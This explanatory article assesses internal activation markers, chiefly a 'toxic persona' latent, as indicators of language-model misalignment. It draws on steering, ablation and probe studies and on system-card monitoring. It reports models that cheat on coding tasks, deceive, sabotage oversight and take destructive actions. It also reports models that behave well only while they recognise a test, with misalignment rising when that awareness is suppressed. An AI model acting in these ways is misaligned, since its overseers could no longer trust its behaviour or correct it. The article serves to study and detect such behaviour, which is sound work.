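The best probe subtracts x₂ from x₁, which cancels formality and leaves a perfect measure of lying. Steering along the probe's weights would raise x₁ and lower x₂, but lying does not affect x₂.

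Al Zami and colleagues collected 190 cases in which the model had answered "I do not know the answer," including 78 in which it knew. The persona direction distinguished these lies from honest answers no better than the best random directions did. It may therefore control how the model speaks more than whether it lies. Al Zami and colleagues think its effect on disclosure may also work through speaking style.

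### The five criteria applied to AI

Gottesman and Gould's criteria have reasonable counterparts for AI models, and researchers have at least partly tested each counterpart for the toxic persona latent.

| Criterion for an endophenotype | Counterpart for an internal marker | Evidence on the toxic persona latent |
|---|---|---|
| Associated with the illness | Stronger in misaligned models | It separated misaligned from aligned models perfectly |
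| Heritable | Depends on training, not only on the current prompt | It rose with the share of bad training data, but prompts also affect it |
| State-independent | Visible while the model behaves well | It stayed raised in a model whose misalignment had almost disappeared |
| Found with the illness within families | Among copies of one original model, those with the marker misbehave | True after training on artificial bad advice, less clear after training on human-written data |
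| More common in unaffected relatives | Stronger in well-behaved models that share some of the harmful training | It rose when 5% of the training data was bad, before any misalignment appeared |

The result for "unaffected relatives" is the most useful for developers. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad, but the latent was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%. The model gave no malicious answers at that level, so the latent could not have been reacting only to them.

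The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% for misbehaviour on the main test. On other tests, that model deceived more and was more likely to sabotage oversight, so the latent may have detected misbehaviour that the main test missed.

Researchers have tested state independence less. After Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned model on good health advice, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned, but the latent's activation did not return to its original level. This could mean that some risk remained, or that the latent no longer had much effect. The latent also responds to passing states. Prompts that tell an unmodified model to play a character without rules activate it strongly, so developers should compare models on the same prompts.

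The family criterion has an exception. Some copies of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after training on human-written data, even though the latent was not very active in those copies. Wang and colleagues suspect that many of these answers were garbled rather than malicious. Any that were truly misaligned must have arisen in another way.

Like an endophenotype, a marker could meet all five criteria without being a cause. The evidence that the toxic persona causes misalignment comes from steering.

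### What steering and ablation leave open

Steering may push a model into a state it would never reach by itself. Al Zami and colleagues added a push equal to 30% of the length of the activation vector. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 activations at each layer, so if their variation were spread evenly over all directions, the push would be about 27 times the usual variation along any one of them. The variation is uneven, so the true figure for a persona direction could be much smaller, but a push this large could still change behaviour in unnatural ways. Comparing it with random pushes of the same size helps test whether size alone explains the effect, and in this experiment two random directions did not reduce disclosure.

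Even steering at a realistic strength shows only that a marker can cause misbehaviour, not that it usually does. Wang and colleagues found that steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent could produce factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any single latent. The toxic persona is therefore probably a partial mediator, as cognition may be in schizophrenia.

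Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning does use this route. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards the toxic persona latent, it became better at predicting the bad advice in every incorrect dataset they had. Training rewards that improvement, so it favours strengthening the latent.

To measure how much of the misalignment passes through a marker, researchers could return the marker in a misaligned model to its level in the original model and calculate

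share through the marker = (misaligned rate − rate after restoring the marker) / (misaligned rate − original rate)

If fine-tuning raises misaligned answers from 0% to 40%, and restoring the marker lowers them to 30%, a quarter of the increase depends on the marker. Restoring the marker is a fairer test than steering because it keeps the marker within its normal range.

The calculation can still mislead when a model has two routes that can each produce the misbehaviour alone, because removing either one changes nothing and both seem unimportant. Other routes may also explain why Nadaf eliminated only about a third of the misalignment when he removed the reckless-speaker dimensions after training.

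*Where is the Mind?* proposes that a persona vector works like a gateway, selecting which of many later processes will run, and suggests testing this by steering at different layers. If the proposal is right, steering should work in early or middle layers and fail once those processes have begun. If steering worked equally well in the last layers, that would suggest the vector mainly changes the choice of words.

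### Internal markers in system cards

Developers already use internal markers when they assess new models, and they publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. In the alignment assessment for the 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoder features and other ways of reading activations.

Anthropic also used markers during training for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an outside writer's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, an automated system monitored features for deception, reward hacking, distress and awareness of being tested. It regularly sampled records from the later stages of training and flagged some for attention. A marker does not have to be a cause to help find the right records. But it can lose its value as a warning if training acts on it.

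Anthropic also tested whether some markers affect behaviour. Its *White-Box Interpretability* reports that steering Mythos Preview with vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions, while vectors for unpleasant emotions reduced them. Many people would have guessed the opposite, so a marker's name is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

Another use is to check safety tests, since a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that weakened the model's internal representation of being tested and measured the effect on its behaviour. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, says that subtracting a vector for such a representation raised the model's misalignment score from 0% to 8%.

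The higher score may be closer to how the model would behave in ordinary use. But the subtraction could have caused some of the misbehaviour by disturbing the model. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would help separate these explanations. If they left the score near 0%, general disturbance would be an unlikely cause, though subtracting the original vector might still affect something other than awareness of the test.
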